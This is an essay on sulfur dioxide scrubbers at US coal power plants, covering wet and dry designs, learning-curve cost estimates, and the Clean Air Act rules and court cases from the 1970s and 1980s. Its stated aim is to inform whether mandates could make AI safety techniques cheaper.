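# Learning curves for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under the Clean Air Act, and whether mandates could make AI safety techniques cheaper

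## What a scrubber does and how a learning curve measures its cost

A sulfur dioxide scrubber removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust of a coal-fired power station before it leaves the chimney. Coal contains sulfur, and burning it turns most of that sulfur into sulfur dioxide, a gas that irritates the eyes, nose and throat and contributes to acid rain. US power companies had almost no scrubbers until federal clean air law gave them a reason to install them in the 1970s. Over the following decades, scrubbers became cheaper to build and run, and they captured more of the gas. How much of that improvement the law caused bears on whether requiring AI safety techniques could also make them cheaper. These techniques make an AI system less likely to cause harm or make harm easier to detect.

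### Inside a wet limestone scrubber

Engineers call the technology flue-gas desulfurization (FGD), and the most common type is the wet limestone scrubber. Sorrels, Baynham and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Wet and Dry Scrubbers for Acid Gas Control*, part of a cost manual for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A ball mill grinds limestone into grains of 5 to 20 micrometers, and a tank mixes them with water. Pumps carry this slurry to the absorber, usually an upright tower, where nozzles spray it downward. The exhaust gas enters at the bottom, at roughly 150 to 370°C, and rises through the falling droplets. The cleanest gas meets the freshest slurry at the top, so the slurry absorbs sulfur dioxide from the gas the whole way up. A mist eliminator then catches stray droplets, and some plants reheat the gas so that acid does not condense in the ducts.

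Limestone is mostly calcium carbonate, which barely dissolves in plain water. Sulfur dioxide makes the water acidic and the acid dissolves the limestone, so the pollutant sets off the reaction that captures it. With enough oxygen present, the overall result is:

SO₂ + CaCO₃ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

The solid on the right is gypsum. Operators control the process through the slurry's acidity, usually keeping its pH between 5 and 6. A falling pH means that more sulfur dioxide is arriving, so they add more limestone. They can also spray more slurry for each cubic foot of gas, which raises both the share of sulfur dioxide captured and the running cost.

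The spent slurry falls to the bottom of the tower. If the only oxygen comes from the exhaust gas, much of the product remains calcium sulfite, which forms a soft sludge that is hard to dry and worth very little. Many plants therefore blow air into the reaction tank, a step called forced oxidation. The product is then about 90 percent gypsum, in crystals large enough to settle and drain easily. Makers of wallboard and cement buy gypsum, but a plant with no buyer nearby sends it to a landfill.

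Forced oxidation needs extra blowers, but it reduces scale, one of the technology's oldest problems. Scale forms when gypsum crystallizes inside the tower and hardens on the walls and in the ducts. According to EPA's *Flue Gas Desulfurization* (2020), a short technical fact sheet, much less scale forms when the gypsum crystallizes in the tank and leaves before the slurry returns to the tower. The other old problem is corrosion, because gas entering the absorber can have a pH as low as 1. Sorrels and colleagues estimate that high-alloy steels or rubber linings add 10 to 20 percent to the capital cost. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), a history of sulfur dioxide control in the United States, attributes much of the expense of early scrubbers to scale and corrosion. People can get better at solving both problems, which is why one might expect the cost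 of a scrubber to fall.

### Dry scrubbers and low-sulfur coal

A dry scrubber also uses an alkaline material, normally lime, but with far less water. In the most common design, the spray dryer, an atomizer sprays a thick lime slurry into the hot gas. The water evaporates, the lime reacts with the sulfur dioxide, and a fabric filter collects the resulting powder. This leaves no wastewater to treat, and the vessel can be made of ordinary carbon steel. However, lime costs more than limestone (about $75 a ton versus $28 in 2016), and the powder has no market comparable to gypsum's.

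According to Sorrels and colleagues, spray dryers typically remove 85 to 95 percent of sulfur dioxide and wet scrubbers 90 to 98 percent, with new wet designs reaching 99 percent. Spray dryers mostly serve plants that burn coal with less than 1.5 percent sulfur. The average installed cost that US plants had reported by 2018 was $37 million for a spray dryer and $114 million for a wet scrubber. This difference overstates how much a spray dryer saves, because dry scrubbers tend to go on smaller units. Taylor and colleagues found that wet scrubbers made up roughly 87 percent of world scrubber capacity around 2000, and wet scrubbers using limestone about 72 percent. They attribute the wet scrubbers' share to higher removal, the larger plants that wet scrubbers can serve and the way both interacted with government rules. The IEA Clean Coal Centre's *Wet scrubbers for SO2 control* attributes limestone's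 lead over other reagents to its being cheap and easy to get.

A power company can also avoid buying a scrubber by switching to low-sulfur coal, which can cut emissions a good deal. The sulfur content of coal runs from under 0.5 percent to over 5 percent by weight, and US plants in the early 1970s burned coal averaging about 2.5 percent, according to Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*. Companies can also wash sulfur out of coal before burning it, but commercial methods remove less than 30 percent of the sulfur. Some companies built tall stacks, which spread the gas over a wider area but capture none of it.

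A legal limit on sulfur dioxide emissions does not necessarily require scrubbers, because some plants can comply by switching to low-sulfur coal. The limit creates demand for scrubbers only where switching is insufficient or too expensive. The first federal standard for new coal plants, in 1971, let companies choose either method.

### Capital cost, operating cost and removal efficiency

Three numbers describe a scrubber's cost and performance. Capital cost is the cost of building it, in dollars per kilowatt of the plant's generating capacity. Operating cost is the yearly cost of running, maintaining and supervising it. Removal efficiency is the percentage of incoming sulfur dioxide that it removes.

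Sorrels and colleagues work through a case that shows all three. They take an existing 500-megawatt plant whose coal would release 3.0 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, and require the scrubber to cut this to 0.15 pounds. The removal efficiency is (3.0 − 0.15) / 3.0, or 95 percent. They estimate the capital cost at $244 million in 2016 dollars, or $488 per kilowatt.

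The manual's formulas and prices give the operating cost for a plant running 8,000 hours a year. The scrubber uses about 12 tons of limestone an hour, which costs about $2.9 million a year. Its pumps and fans draw around 1.7 percent of the plant's output, which costs about $2.4 million. Twelve additional full-time workers cost $1.5 million, and maintenance, at 1.5 percent of the capital cost, adds $3.7 million. Waste disposal is the largest expense, at about $5 million, assuming $30 a ton. A plant that uses forced oxidation and can sell its gypsum avoids most of that expense.

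When a scrubber's removal efficiency is already high, a small increase can greatly reduce emissions. Raising it from 90 to 98 percent reduces the share of sulfur dioxide that escapes from 10 percent to 2 percent, a fivefold reduction.

A scrubber's capital cost depends heavily on the plant where it is installed. In the EPA manual, the cost of the main components is proportional to plant capacity raised to the power 0.716, so doubling the plant's size raises their cost by about 64 percent and lowers their cost per kilowatt by about 18 percent. Fitting a scrubber to an existing plant typically costs 30 percent more than including one in a new plant. If the industry moved from small old plants to large new ones, the average cost per kilowatt would therefore fall sharply even without any learning. To make costs comparable over time, Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for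 environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, priced every scrubber as if it served the same 500-megawatt plant, burning coal with 3.5 percent sulfur and removing 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide. The drawback is that this comparison misses any gain in removal beyond 90 percent.

### The learning curve

The usual tool for describing such a fall in cost comes from aircraft manufacturing. T. P. Wright found that the average labor needed to build a given model of Boeing aircraft dropped steadily with each one produced, and he proposed a simple equation for the pattern. Later researchers applied it to many other products:

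y = a x^(-b)

Here x is cumulative production, which for scrubbers means the total capacity of all the plants ever fitted with them. The cost of the next unit is y, and the researcher estimates the constants a and b from the data. A larger b means that cost falls faster as x grows.

In this equation, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by the same factor, because a(2x)^(-b) / [a x^(-b)] = 2^(-b) whatever the starting point. This factor is the progress ratio, the fraction of the cost that remains after a doubling. The learning rate is the fraction saved, 1 − 2^(-b).

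Rubin and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 11 percent for the capital cost of wet limestone scrubbers, which gives a progress ratio of 0.89 and a b of about 0.168. At that rate, a scrubber that costs $100 per kilowatt at the start would cost $89 after one doubling of cumulative capacity, $79 after two and just under $50 after six. Six doublings multiply capacity by 64, so an industry that begins with 1,000 megawatts of scrubbed capacity would reach half the original cost at about 64,000 megawatts. The sixth doubling would account for 32,000 of those megawatts.

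Each megawatt installed early therefore lowers costs much more than one installed later. Small differences in the learning rate also compound. Rubin and colleagues cite reviews of energy technologies that found rates from −14 percent (costs rose with experience) to 34 percent, with a median of 16 percent. At that median, halving the cost takes about four doublings, or 16 times the starting capacity instead of 64.

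The equation describes a correlation between cumulative capacity and price, which both changed over the same years, so it doesn't show that building more scrubbers made them cheaper. Cumulative capacity can only go up, so anything else that improved over time will correlate with it. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat capacity as a stand-in for all the knowledge gained from research, demonstration projects and running real plants, because the data were too limited to separate the contributions. They add that competition among vendors may have contributed to the price drop. Most studies use the price a power company paid rather than the vendor's own cost, so a fall in vendors' profit margins would look the same as better engineering. Larger factories or longer production runs would also lower the price, but through economies of scale rather than learning.

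Lower prices may also lead to more installations, rather than the reverse, since buyers order more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Regulation makes this less of a concern for scrubbers, because a company required to install one has to buy it at whatever the price is. But price could still affect orders from companies under the looser rules, which could compare the price of a scrubber with that of low-sulfur coal.

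The constant learning rate is also an assumption. Rubin and colleagues expected the rate to decline as scrubbers matured, typically after 30 to 40 years, and cautioned against projecting it over 50 or 100 years. A learning curve is best read as a summary of how costs changed over a particular period of deployment. Forecasting costs or judging what a policy achieved also requires evidence about where the savings came from.

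### How invention reaches the power plant

Taylor and colleagues divide innovation into four activities. Invention is the creation of an idea, sketch or model for a new device or process, as when a chemist devises a new additive for the slurry. Adoption is the first commercial use of the invention, and diffusion is the spread of that use. Learning by doing is the improvement that comes after adoption, when daily operation exposes problems that nobody foresaw in the design. For example, a crew might work out how to keep the spray nozzles clear.

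These activities overlap and influence one another. Blocked nozzles at one plant can prompt a vendor to apply for a patent on an improved nozzle, which then goes into the next plant that orders a scrubber. Much of this improvement depends on having scrubbers in service, and laboratory work can replace only part of that experience.

Governments can influence this process in two ways. Technology-push is support for invention through research, development and demonstration, such as paying for a test scrubber at a working power plant. It lowers the price at which vendors can supply the equipment. Demand-pull is the incentive to invent that comes from having a market to sell into. Customers create that market for most products, but a scrubber produces nothing its owner wants except some gypsum, and everyone downwind gets cleaner air whether or not they paid for it. Taylor and colleagues conclude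 that government defines the whole market for this kind of equipment. An emission limit strict enough to require scrubbers is almost purely demand-pull, and even the expectation of such a limit can prompt vendors to start work.

The United States government funded scrubber research during the same decades in which it tightened emissions rules. Both could have lowered costs as capacity grew, so we can't tell from an 11 percent learning rate which contributed more.

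## 1926 to 1977: public research, the first federal standards and unreliable early scrubbers

### Scrubbing before the law required it

Power stations scrubbed sulfur dioxide from their exhaust decades before American law required it. The first was London's Battersea station in 1926, according to Taylor's dissertation on the history of the technology, *The Influence of Government Actions on Innovative Activities* (2001). Alkaline water from the Thames supplied most of the reagent, and the station returned the used water to the river. Full-scale limestone scrubbers followed in England in 1933, according to the National Academies' review of scrubber performance, *Flue Gas Desulfurization* (1975). London's Fulham station ran four of them from about 1938, each treating the gas from 45 megawatts of capacity. It shut them down in 1940 in case their vapor plume attracted enemy aircraft. By then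 they had corroded so badly that the station would have had to rebuild them to use them again after the war.

Government agencies did much of the early work in the United States. Before 1955 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company that burned a lot of high-sulfur coal, studied wet scrubbing and built a pilot plant that absorbed sulfur dioxide in an ammonia solution. According to Taylor and colleagues, the Bureau of Mines and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began testing materials for dry scrubbing in 1957 and spent much of the 1960s looking for cheaper ones. In 1969 TVA and the federal air pollution agency tried dry limestone injection at full scale, which puts limestone directly into the boiler and uses no wet scrubber. The National Academies later listed a 175-megawatt test of this process at TVA's Shawnee plant, which cost $4 million to $5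 million, among the field's expensive failures.

Congress passed three major air pollution acts in these years, and all three paid for research without requiring anyone to buy equipment. The Air Pollution Control Act of 1955 authorized $5 million a year for research, demonstration projects and grants to state and local agencies, but set no emission limits or deadlines. The Clean Air Act of 1963 provided $95 million over four years and let the federal government take legal action against interstate polluters, but this power was too limited to create much demand for equipment.

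Drafts of the Air Quality Act of 1967 contained national standards, but Congress dropped them and told the states to set their own, with federal intervention if a state failed to do so within 15 months. The coal industry, worried by New York City's restrictions on high-sulfur coal, had lobbied for more research, and the act provided $125 million for work on cleaner combustion. Vendors could tell from these laws that the federal government was interested in sulfur dioxide, but not how many scrubbers anyone would order or when, and inventors filed only a handful of patents a year.

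A few companies went ahead anyway. In 1966 the boiler maker Combustion Engineering tested a system at a Detroit Edison plant that injected limestone into the boiler and then scrubbed the gas. In pilot form, the design removed 98 percent of the sulfur dioxide. But when power companies in St. Louis and in Lawrence, Kansas, installed it at full scale in 1968, the equipment plugged. The National Academies put the cost of the St. Louis attempt at $10 million to $15 million. EPA was still urging power companies to use the process in early 1972, but by 1975 nobody offered it for sale.

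Japan made faster progress. A large sulfuric acid plant there began running a lime scrubber in 1966, and power and chemical companies followed with much bigger units in the early 1970s. The National Academies believed that 19 commercial scrubbers were working successfully in early 1975, 14 in Japan and five in the United States. But 13 of the Japanese units cleaned exhaust from burning oil. The Academies warned that a process proven on oil would generally need refinement and a new demonstration before it could work on coal, partly because coal's fly ash interferes with the chemistry and the machinery. The one Japanese unit on coal, at Mitsui's Miike works, ran steadily from 1972, but under easy conditions. Its load was constant, its coal was low in chlorine, and in practice it was allowed to discharge salty water.

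### The 1970 Act and the 1.2-pound limit

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 changed the incentives for both existing and new plants. For existing plants, the newly created EPA set national limits on sulfur dioxide in outdoor air, at 0.14 parts per million averaged over a day and 0.03 averaged over a year. Each state had nine months to submit a plan for meeting them, and most compliance deadlines fell between 1975 and 1977. A company that violated its state's plan risked fines of up to $25,000 a day, and individuals risked up to a year in prison. EPA could not consider whether compliance was affordable or technically possible when it set these health-based limits.

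The act required EPA to base emission limits for new plants on the best system of emission reduction that had been "adequately demonstrated," taking cost into account. In December 1971 EPA issued the first new source standard (a federal emission limit for newly built or substantially modified plants). It limited large coal-fired boilers to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of heat in their fuel.

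EPA based this number on what it believed scrubbers could do. The high-sulfur eastern coal that most plants burned would release about 4 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu. EPA judged that scrubbers could demonstrably remove at least 70 percent of it, which would leave at most 1.2 pounds.

A company could also meet the limit without a scrubber by burning coal with about 0.7 percent sulfur or less. Sulfur doubles in weight when it becomes sulfur dioxide, so a pound of coal with 0.7 percent sulfur releases 0.014 pounds of the gas. At 12,000 Btu per pound of coal, that is just under 1.2 pounds per million Btu. Most of this coal lay in the West, far from the plants, so it was expensive to transport. It also burned differently in boilers built for eastern coal, and EPA doubted there was enough of it. Washing coal or blending in low-sulfur coal could help plants that needed only a modest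 reduction.

For existing plants, power companies preferred tall stacks and intermittent control to scrubbers. Intermittent control meant cutting output or switching to cleaner coal only when the weather trapped pollution near the ground. Both methods could keep local air within the limits without much reducing a plant's annual sulfur dioxide emissions. EPA withdrew its support for them between 1973 and 1976, as evidence grew that sulfur compounds travel long distances. It would accept them as a stopgap but wanted scrubbers as the permanent solution, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* (1975). The same article describes a $3.5 million publicity campaign against scrubbers by American Electric Power, a large coal-burning utility.

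### What counts as "adequately demonstrated"

The power companies mainly argued in court that scrubbers did not work well enough for the government to rely on them. Only three commercial scrubbers were running at US power plants when EPA issued the 1971 standard, and the oldest closed that year. EPA at first offered little explanation, stating that in its Administrator's judgment suitable control systems had been adequately demonstrated. The D.C. Circuit quoted that statement in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a challenge to the matching standard for cement plants. EPA published a fuller justification in March 1972, after the same court had demanded one for a different air quality rule.

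The court decided the utilities' own challenge in September 1973. In *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Tamm (1973) distinguished two requirements that the companies had treated as one. The system had to be adequately demonstrated, which meant reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient and not exorbitantly expensive or environmentally harmful. The emission limit only had to be achievable with that system, so EPA could adopt it even if no existing plant met it at all times and the industry did not achieve it routinely. But EPA could not base a limit on what Tamm called a "crystal ball inquiry."

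The evidence on scrubbers was thin even by this test. EPA's measurements showed that a scrubber already in service narrowly missed the 1.2-pound limit. Tamm upheld the limit as a reasonable judgment because EPA also had prototype data and vendor guarantees. Vendors such as Babcock & Wilcox were guaranteeing more than 80 percent removal at plants still under construction, and coal of average sulfur content needed only 70 to 75 percent. Tamm thus counted guarantees for equipment that had yet to run as part of the demonstration. The ruling left room for what regulators call technology-forcing regulation, a requirement that existing technology cannot yet meet, or cannot meet reliably or cheaply.

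The court sided with EPA on some points but sent the standard back for more explanation of how plants would dispose of the scrubber sludge and what should happen during startups and breakdowns. It also questioned a rule that relied on inspectors to judge a plume's opacity by eye. EPA worried that the technical basis for the standard would not survive repeated lawsuits.

Other suits challenged the state plans for existing plants. In *Buckeye Power, Inc. v. Env't Prot. Agency* (1973), companies claimed before the Sixth Circuit that no feasible technology could remove enough sulfur from their emissions. In *Duquesne Light Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Judge Adams, 1975), Pennsylvania utilities asked the Third Circuit to find that scrubbers were neither economically nor technologically feasible for their plants in the time allowed. The Supreme Court ruled in *Union Electric Co.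 v. EPA* (1976) that the agency need not consider feasibility when approving a state plan, so an existing plant could no longer defeat its state's limit by showing that scrubbers were unreliable.

By then the legal uncertainty had lasted more than four years, and Congress had added to it. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress passed an energy act in June 1974 that encouraged the use of domestic coal and let some plants delay final compliance until 1979. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) described the act as an explicit but lukewarm endorsement of scrubbers.

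### Corrosion, scale and plugging

The companies' complaints about reliability had a good deal of truth in them. In October and November 1973, EPA held a national hearing on power plants' compliance. Many plants were still over their limits, most with about a year and a half left to comply, according to *Flue gas desulfurization. Installations and operations*, a summary of the hearing. Witnesses described corroded metal, clogged mist eliminators, and failures in fans, pumps and the heaters that warmed the cleaned gas. Sludge disposal was another widely acknowledged problem.

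One of the worst cases was Kansas City Power & Light's La Cygne plant, which started its scrubber in February 1973. The plant burned coal with 5.5 percent sulfur, and deposits built up quickly. Workers had to climb into each of the seven scrubber modules about every five days to clear them, so the operators shut down one or two modules every night. The scrubbers could not handle the plant's full flow of gas, so the company reduced the plant's rated output from 820 to 700 megawatts. The company considered the system workable because it could generate less power in the early morning, an option that few owners of large new plants had. The Kansas utility regulator initially refused to let the company include the scrubber in the investment used to set customers' rates.

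At Commonwealth Edison's Will County plant in Illinois, a smaller scrubber of similar design kept fouling on coal with 3 percent sulfur. It ran well from April 1974, after the company blended in western coal to lower the average sulfur content to about 1.5 percent. At the Phillips station near Pittsburgh, Duquesne Light expected to stop for cleaning once or twice a month and also had unplanned shutdowns when the mist eliminators plugged.

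The chemistry made these failures hard to predict. Some of the captured sulfur dioxide always oxidizes and forms dissolved gypsum. The slurry can carry more gypsum than it would hold at equilibrium, but the National Academies put the practical limit for limestone scrubbers of the usual design at about 130 percent of saturation. Beyond that, gypsum crystallized on nozzles, walls and mist eliminators faster than operators could tolerate. Coal with more sulfur made this worse, and fly ash could too.

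Acidity was also hard to control. If the pH fell below about 4.8, adding more limestone might not raise it again, because calcium sulfite coated the limestone particles and stopped them from dissolving. Operators then had to dump all the slurry and start over. Large towers were harder to control than small ones because gas and slurry mixed less evenly in them, so one part of the tower could become too acidic while the average reading looked normal.

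Plants could reduce some of these problems by washing the equipment with plenty of fresh water, but that produced salty wastewater that most eastern sites could not discharge. Recirculating the water kept it out of rivers but let chloride from the coal build up in the slurry, which made scale more likely.

Even a successful scrubber could be difficult to copy. One at the Paddy's Run plant in Louisville, Kentucky, ran reliably on a 65-megawatt unit from 1973. It used waste lime from acetylene manufacture, and a six-week trial with ordinary limestone failed. The plant also burned coal with very little chlorine. Far less sulfite oxidized there than at other plants, and most specialists could not explain why.

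Whether scrubbers were "demonstrated" therefore depended on the coal and on the standard of proof. In 1970 an expert panel had defined proven reliability as more than a year of satisfactory operation at 100 megawatts or more, and both sides quoted that definition. Hearing examiners in Ohio found scrubbers unreliable. The National Academies put the chance of reliable performance above 90 percent for a lime scrubber on medium-sulfur coal with very little chlorine, but considered the chemistry too poorly understood for confident design at higher chlorine levels. They also rejected the argument that the many scrubbers on order proved the technology was ready, and advised buyers to treat their units as experiments. Still, they expected a well-planned research program to solve the remaining problems soon.

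EPA was right that scrubbers could eventually meet the limit, but many could not yet do so dependably, as the power companies argued. This is roughly what one would expect in the first years of a technology-forcing rule. According to the EPRI Journal (1982), published by the utilities' research institute, many companies paid extra for low-sulfur coal in the mid-1970s to avoid the cost and trouble of scrubbers.

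### Shawnee and the 1975 spending peak

EPA's main technical response was a test facility that opened in April 1972 at TVA's Shawnee plant in Kentucky. The engineering firm Bechtel built three scrubbers side by side, each treating the exhaust from 10 megawatts of capacity. *EPA alkali scrubbing test facility*, which covers the work through October 1974, describes the three designs. One combined a narrow throat, where fast-moving gas broke up the slurry, with a spray tower. Another passed the gas through a bed of moving plastic balls, and the third through a bed of marbles. Engineers varied the operating conditions one after another to measure their effect on sulfur dioxide removal, then ran the scrubbers on lime and limestone for long periods to see what broke.

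By early 1975 they had found a way to run limestone without heavy scaling while recirculating the water. They sprayed more slurry for each cubic foot of gas, kept about 15 percent solids in it, and held it in the reaction tank for around 20 minutes, so that less gypsum remained to form scale in the tower. They also slowed the gas from 12.8 to 9 feet per second. One run under these conditions lasted 2,000 hours. But the slower gas reduced the scrubber's capacity from 10 megawatts to about 7, so a full-size plant would have needed a considerably larger tower to use the same method. When TVA designed a 550-megawatt scrubber for its Widows Creek plant, its engineers did not want to pay for a scrubber that large, so they looked for a cheaper solution.

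Problems with the mist eliminator took longer to solve. Between October 1974 and April 1975, the spray tower stayed essentially clean for 823 hours on lime with intermittent washing, according to the next *EPA alkali scrubbing test facility* report. Over the following year it ran for 1,143 hours with the gas flow varying as it would at a working power plant, again without reliability problems. But a similar mist eliminator plugged when the ball-filled scrubber ran on limestone, according to the second progress report. By June 1978, according to the final *EPA alkali scrubbing test facility* report, the engineers had shown that the mist eliminator was much easier to keep clean if the scrubber used up more of its alkali, and had developed a form of forced oxidation. Taylor and colleagues consider Shawnee key to the scrubbers now in use around the world.

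EPA also ran a tiny scrubber in North Carolina, with a hundredth of each Shawnee unit's capacity. Experiments there helped explain how a lime scrubber could keep its slurry below gypsum saturation. This work became widely known only when EPA convened a meeting in Atlanta in November 1974, three years after it had issued the standard. EPA had begun funding a regular scrubber conference in 1973, and in 1974 it hired a consulting firm to survey all US scrubbers every two months, so operators could now learn from faults at other plants.

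Federal spending on sulfur dioxide control research rose to a sharp peak in fiscal year 1975, then fell and stayed lower for most of the next 15 years. Taylor and colleagues attribute the increase to EPA's wish to prove conclusively that wet limestone scrubbers were feasible and affordable, because utilities were still resisting them and further lawsuits might overturn the standard. Because the regulation caused some of the research, it is harder to treat the two as rival explanations for what happened to scrubbers afterwards.

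Some contemporaries thought the government was doing work that companies should have done. In 1977 the National Research Council argued that EPA's legal mandates gave private firms too little incentive to invest in pollution control research. It added that people would always suspect EPA's findings, because the agency was a party to the disputes those findings were meant to settle. Still, the four scrubber vendors that specialized in air pollution control spent about $9 million on research and development in 1976, although much of their business was dust-control equipment.

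### The first buyers and the first vendors

The number of commercial scrubbers at US power plants grew roughly tenfold in the five years after the 1971 standard for new sources. Taylor calculates that 72 percent of the scrubbers that started up between 1973 and 1976 were retrofits to existing plants, despite the extra cost. Only about a tenth of the new coal-fired boilers that opened in those years had a scrubber. Power plants take years to build, so many of these boilers were probably under way before the standard took effect. State limits, some of them stricter than the federal standard, therefore created more of the early market than the federal standard did. Much of this demand still resulted from federal law, because the 1970 Act had required the states to write their plans.

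Vendors responded quickly, and the number of US companies selling scrubbers to power plants grew from one in 1971 to ten by 1974 and sixteen by the end of the decade. Most were boiler makers, engineering firms or large conglomerates for which pollution control was a sideline, and only one, Research-Cottrell, earned more than half its revenue from it. The companies had expected a boom, but most had lower gross profit margins than large US industrial firms in general, and three of the sixteen eventually left the business.

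Vendors and power companies had to learn how to run scrubbers as well as build them. Power companies had traditionally employed electrical and mechanical engineers and very few chemists. In 1976 their research institute told them to hire chemical staff, stop relying on vendors' guarantees, and give the scrubber the same priority as the rest of the plant. Many companies also bought spare scrubber modules so that they could clean one while the others ran, which improved reliability but raised the capital cost. By 1976 the average scrubber ran for about 80 to 95 percent of its boiler's operating hours, but removal efficiency still varied from 40 to 90 percent.

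## 1977 to 1990: scrubbers required on new coal plants

### A standard that clean coal could not meet

In August 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act again and ended the use of low-sulfur coal as the main alternative to scrubbers at new plants. The 1971 standard limited only what left the chimney, so a company could comply by burning that coal. In the 1977 Amendments, Congress told EPA to also require new plants to cut emissions by a set percentage of what they would have released with no controls. Even a plant burning low-sulfur coal would have to remove most of the remaining sulfur dioxide. The act did not explicitly require scrubbers, and one subsection barred EPA from requiring a particular design.

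EPA issued the new standard in June 1979. It kept the ceiling of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu and required 90 percent removal, but a plant could remove as little as 70 percent if its emissions were below 0.6 pounds. Coal that would release 1.2 pounds untreated had met the 1971 standard but now needed 70 percent removal, which left 0.36 pounds. Typical eastern coal, at 4 pounds, needed 85 percent removal to reach 0.6, and coal at 6 pounds or more needed at least 90 percent. Washing the coal removed too little sulfur to satisfy the rule, and inventors soon filed far fewer patents on coal washing.

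### Coal-mining politics

The percentage requirement owed much to the politics of coal mining. Ackerman and Hassler tell this history in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), and Taylor follows their account closely. Environmental groups wanted new plants to emit less than 1.2 pounds. The coal lobby wanted to keep that ceiling but have power companies meet it with scrubbers, so that they could keep buying high-sulfur coal for new plants. A percentage requirement suited both groups, because a company that has to buy a scrubber anyway has less reason to pay for low-sulfur coal from the West.

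The act left EPA to choose the percentage, which took almost two years. In late 1977 one EPA office proposed that every new coal plant remove 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide, the most that the best scrubbers could then achieve. The agency's planning office began modeling an alternative called partial scrubbing, in which some plants could remove less and save on running costs. The new Department of Energy also preferred partial scrubbing. EPA missed its deadline of August 1978, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, obtained a court order for a decision by June 1979.

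By January 1979 the planning office favored a lower ceiling of 0.55 pounds. No untreated coal could meet that limit, but a plant burning fairly clean coal could have met it by removing much less than 90 percent of the sulfur. The National Coal Association objected that the ceiling would rule out 75 to 100 percent of the coal mined in Ohio, Illinois, Indiana, northern West Virginia and western Kentucky. The association assumed that scrubbers removed 85 percent, so any coal above about 3.7 pounds would fail. Its estimate left out major eastern deposits of low-sulfur coal, but EPA's Administrator could not ignore it, because the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, came from West Virginia.

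EPA based its compromise on the dry scrubber. Research indicated that dry scrubbers cost less to operate than wet ones at removal rates of 70 percent or below, and in April 1979 EPA began adding estimates of their cost to its model. In the model, a sliding scale cost far less than 90 percent removal everywhere and cut emissions almost as much as the 0.55-pound ceiling. Opponents argued in court that the act required the best system in every situation, but they lost. An engineer whom Taylor interviewed recalled that power companies, which normally refused to buy anything without a track record, were installing seven or eight spray dryers before anyone had demonstrated one at full scale.

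The requirement made low-sulfur coal a much less attractive way to comply. Switching a plant from 4-pound coal to 1.2-pound coal avoids 2.8 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu without a scrubber. Under the 1979 standard, the company would still have had to buy a scrubber to capture another 0.84 pounds. If the same plant burned 4-pound coal, its scrubber would capture 3.4 pounds from a similar volume of gas, so each pound removed cost more with low-sulfur coal. Senators from western states still resented this in 1987. They opposed a federal subsidy for scrubbers elsewhere because their own power companies burned low-sulfur coal and had already paid for scrubbers.

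Ackerman and Hassler's subtitle calls the outcome a multibillion-dollar bailout of high-sulfur coal producers. Later events support the claim that the requirement helped these producers, though not the amount. In 1990, Congress let existing plants choose how to comply, and most switched fuels. But adding a scrubber to an existing plant costs more than including one in a new plant, so their choice doesn't show exactly what new plants would have done.

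### Why demand fell short

The new rule shifted scrubbers toward new plants. Taylor calculates that 69 percent of the scrubbers that started up between 1977 and 1989 served new plants, compared with 28 percent between 1973 and 1976. About 60 percent of the new coal-fired boilers had a scrubber. Many of the others probably fell under the 1971 standard because their owners had started building them before the rule changed.

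Vendors got fewer orders than they had expected. Installations peaked between 1979 and 1983, then declined as companies opened fewer coal plants. Many of the scrubbers installed during the peak were probably ordered before June 1979, so the 1971 standard and the state limits also drove much of it.

The exemption for old plants helps explain the shortfall. Like the 1971 standard, the new one exempted existing plants unless their owners modified them substantially. Exempt plants had to meet only their state's limit, which could be much looser. Taylor and colleagues argue that this gave power companies a reason to rely on existing plants instead of building new ones. In 1985, large generating units with about 17 percent of the country's capacity still emitted more than 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, over four times the effective limit of 0.6 pounds for a new plant burning eastern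 coal.

The exemption reduced scrubber sales by an uncertain amount, because companies might have built fewer coal plants in the 1980s anyway if electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had planned for. Congressional committees approved acid rain bills in 1982, 1984, 1986 and 1987 that would have covered the old plants, but disputes between coal-producing and other regions blocked them all.

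Vendors made up some of the loss abroad. Germany adopted a strict acid rain program in 1983 and installed 35,000 megawatts of scrubbers in four years, a third of them under license from US companies.

### Better chemistry and trained operators

Running a scrubber in the 1970s took a lot of labor. One of the twelve experts Taylor interviewed described a power company that used about forty people on a shift to take a module out of service, replace parts such as nozzles and fan blades, and have it ready again after 24 hours. Crews sometimes cleared deposits with jackhammers or small dynamite charges.

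Engineers eventually had two opposite ways to prevent scale. Forced oxidation makes the gypsum crystallize in the tank, while inhibited oxidation stops most of the sulfite from turning into gypsum.

The Louisville scrubber that ran on waste lime had puzzled specialists in the 1970s, but it turned out to work this way. According to one expert, an engineer at the power company had found the effect "by accident or by extremely clever intuition." EPA and two research contractors, Battelle and Radian, later studied the lime and showed that thiosulfate, a chemical additive, could produce the same effect.

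Power companies could improve their existing scrubbers in several other ways. Organic acids such as adipic acid keep the slurry from turning acidic as quickly when it absorbs sulfur dioxide, so a tower can remove more of the gas or use less slurry. By the end of the 1980s, American companies had added these acids only to existing scrubbers, while German engineers were already including them in new designs. Finer limestone also improved contact between gas and slurry. By then, the best wet scrubbers removed 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide.

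Companies also changed who ran the scrubbers. In 1978 a typical team consisted of boiler operators under a mechanical engineer. In the early 1980s one expert trained workers who had been rotating through the plant in scrubber chemistry and gave them a separate job as chemical operators. He reported higher reliability and slightly higher sulfur dioxide removal. These lessons did not always spread, even within a company, because staff at some plants wanted to outperform the others. Operators also doubted the expertise of outside researchers.

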